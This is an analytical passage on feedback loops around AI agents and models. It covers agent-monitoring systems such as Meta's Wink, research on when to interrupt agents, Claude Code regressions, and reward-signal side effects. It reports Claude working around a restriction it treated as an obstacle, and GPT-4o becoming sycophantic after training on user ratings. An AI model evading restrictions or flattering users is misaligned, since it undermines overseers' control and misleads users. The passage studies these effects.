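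Another repair created a true feedback loop. After a new job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, the developers built a program that compares the list of intended jobs with the actual schedule and can correct differences. A mismatch in how one entry was written made the program add a duplicate to the schedule, which happened three times before the developers stopped its audits from changing anything. Wu reports that the program ended the problem of forgotten jobs, so the failures appear to have shifted from missing jobs to duplicated ones. But ordinary software did the comparing and correcting, with no language model in the loop.

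Wu counted at least 28 silent failures within the 22 incidents, and new forms kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as the defences grew. The developers were also adding features, which can bring new failures with or without extra checks, and no copy of the system ran without the defences, so the steady rate does not establish that new failures replace the ones the defences suppress. Wu's review of the first 15 incidents found that the earlier checks would not have fully prevented any of them, while the checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. The defences therefore seem to have stopped many known failures, even though they did not fully prevent new ones.

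Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives clearer evidence of redistribution. It describes changes to the company's coding agent in March and April 2026. The feedback loop here included people, who changed the product in response to complaints and test results. Some users had found that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, which greatly shortened the wait on most tasks in its own tests. Users then reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher setting about a month later. Its tests had already shown a slight loss of intelligence, but it had misjudged how much users would mind.

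The second change was meant to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy. Anthropic added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It found no loss of quality in several weeks of tests before the release. Afterward, it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and found that the new limits caused a 3 percent drop on one test. Anthropic withdrew the limits after four days. This is good evidence that the instruction caused the drop, because the comparison changed only the prompt. But as with the delays in the HAProxy study, the same change would have caused the same harm without any feedback. It is also unclear whether another way of shortening the answers could have avoided the loss.

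A third problem shows only that checks can miss a bug. To make it cheaper to resume old sessions, Anthropic made a change meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn too, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in resumed sessions. When Anthropic later repeated the automated review with the related code available, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

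### Whether to interrupt an agent

A feedback loop that monitors an agent must determine whether an error needs correcting. *When to Intervene?* examined 1,259 records of agents carrying out desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark, for a final count of 1,403. The records come from benchmarks rather than ordinary use, but they show what agents do when nobody interrupts them.

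The agents recovered from 54.8 percent of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8 percent on web tasks. Half of the recoveries with clear start and end points took at most two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9 percent of its errors on desktop tasks, compared with 45.6 percent for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Intervening at every flagged error would therefore often interrupt an agent that was about to recover.

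Agents completed 60.0 percent of the tasks on which they recovered from every error, 18.0 percent when they recovered from only some, and 20.6 percent when they recovered from none. An easy task makes both recovery and success more likely, so this doesn't prove that recovery caused the success. The researchers also tested whether a program could predict, when an error occurred, whether it would persist. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 28 percent of the errors the program flagged would have resolved themselves, and it missed about 36 percent of those that persisted. The researchers never intervened, so these results can't show how much intervening would help or harm.

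Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, measured both effects directly in simulated household tasks. They ran Qwen3 14B twice from the same point, once without interference and once with an extra "look" command that returned the current state of the room. In one condition the agent's information had been correct all along, and in another they had earlier replaced one observation with an outdated one.

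When the information was correct, 93 of 106 runs succeeded without the extra look. Adding it turned 2 of the 13 failures into successes and 6 of the 93 successes into failures, so the total fell to 89. After an outdated observation, the extra look turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. Both net changes could be due to chance, but the extra look caused the individual reversals, because the model's output was deterministic and the paired runs differed only in that look. The extra look can therefore add failures even when it increases successes overall.

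In a separate test, the full version of the command rescued ten runs, and a version that hid the result from the agent rescued eight of the same ten. Most of the benefit apparently came from the interruption rather than the measurement. A fair test of feedback has to rule out this open-loop effect.

Intervening selectively improved the balance between rescued and spoiled runs. Xiao and colleagues trained a small program to estimate the chance of success with and without the extra look, and to intervene only when the expected benefit was large enough. Over 300 runs on new tasks, it rescued 11 and spoiled 2, raising the success rate from 70.3 to 73.3 percent. It never interrupted an agent whose information was correct.

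The best evidence from a deployed system comes from Meta. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that periodically reads the record of a coding agent's work and looks for departures from the user's instructions, endless loops and repeated mistakes in using tools. When it finds one of these problems, it inserts advice into the agent's conversation. For 15 days, Meta switched the system on for half of its live traffic and off for the other half, which provided a comparison that most records of deployed systems lack.

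According to a language-model judge, agents overcame the detected problem in 91 percent of the conversations in which Wink intervened once. The effects were much smaller in the live comparison, where the share of failed tool calls dropped from 5.29 to 5.07 percent and engineers had to step in 4.2 percent less often per session. The live figures include sessions in which Wink never intervened, but the 91 percent is still a poor estimate of what the loop achieved because it includes agents that would have recovered without advice.

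In another live test, Wink flagged trouble in 15.1 percent of its inspections when it gave advice and 18.6 percent when it only monitored. Both figures come from Wink's own detector, which would miss any shift to other kinds of trouble. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on misbehaviour outside their categories is unknown, and their published results don't show whether the finished code was correct. They did notice that advice about straying from instructions can have the side effect of making an agent stop and ask the user what to do. Some advice arrived after the agent had recovered, because Wink runs in the background to avoid slowing the agent down. The experiment shows a modest reduction in several measured problems, but not whether other problems increased in their place.

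An agent's persistence can cause problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude treated a restriction as an obstacle and worked around it.

### Feedback through training

In the best-known failure of a deployed feedback loop, users' ratings helped train the model, shaping its later replies to everyone rather than the reply in the same conversation. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

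OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave a fuller explanation. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals together determine a reply's score. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

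This could happen if, for example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the primary signal alone favours the honest reply. Once user ratings carry more than a third of the total weight, the flattering reply scores higher overall, even though its primary score is still lower.

OpenAI's tests did not detect the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also compared the new model with the old one on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. Such comparisons rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also used in training, so the test could have the same bias as the training. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results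 and released it.

People watching a wider range of signals then corrected the mistake through a slower feedback loop. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The episode shows a feedback loop making a deployed model worse in a way its tests did not measure. It is weaker evidence that the loop replaced old failures with new ones, because OpenAI does not say which other failures became less common. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody can tell from these accounts how much of the harm came from user ratings alone.

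OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a less harmful side effect in more detail. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent. OpenAI later found that its optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of replies but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, a reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

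OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI believes that training on one style changed the model more generally, and that some of the resulting replies became training examples, creating a feedback loop that reinforced the habit. The habit was a side effect of encouraging a style, so it is not an example of redistribution.

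OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the new model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.
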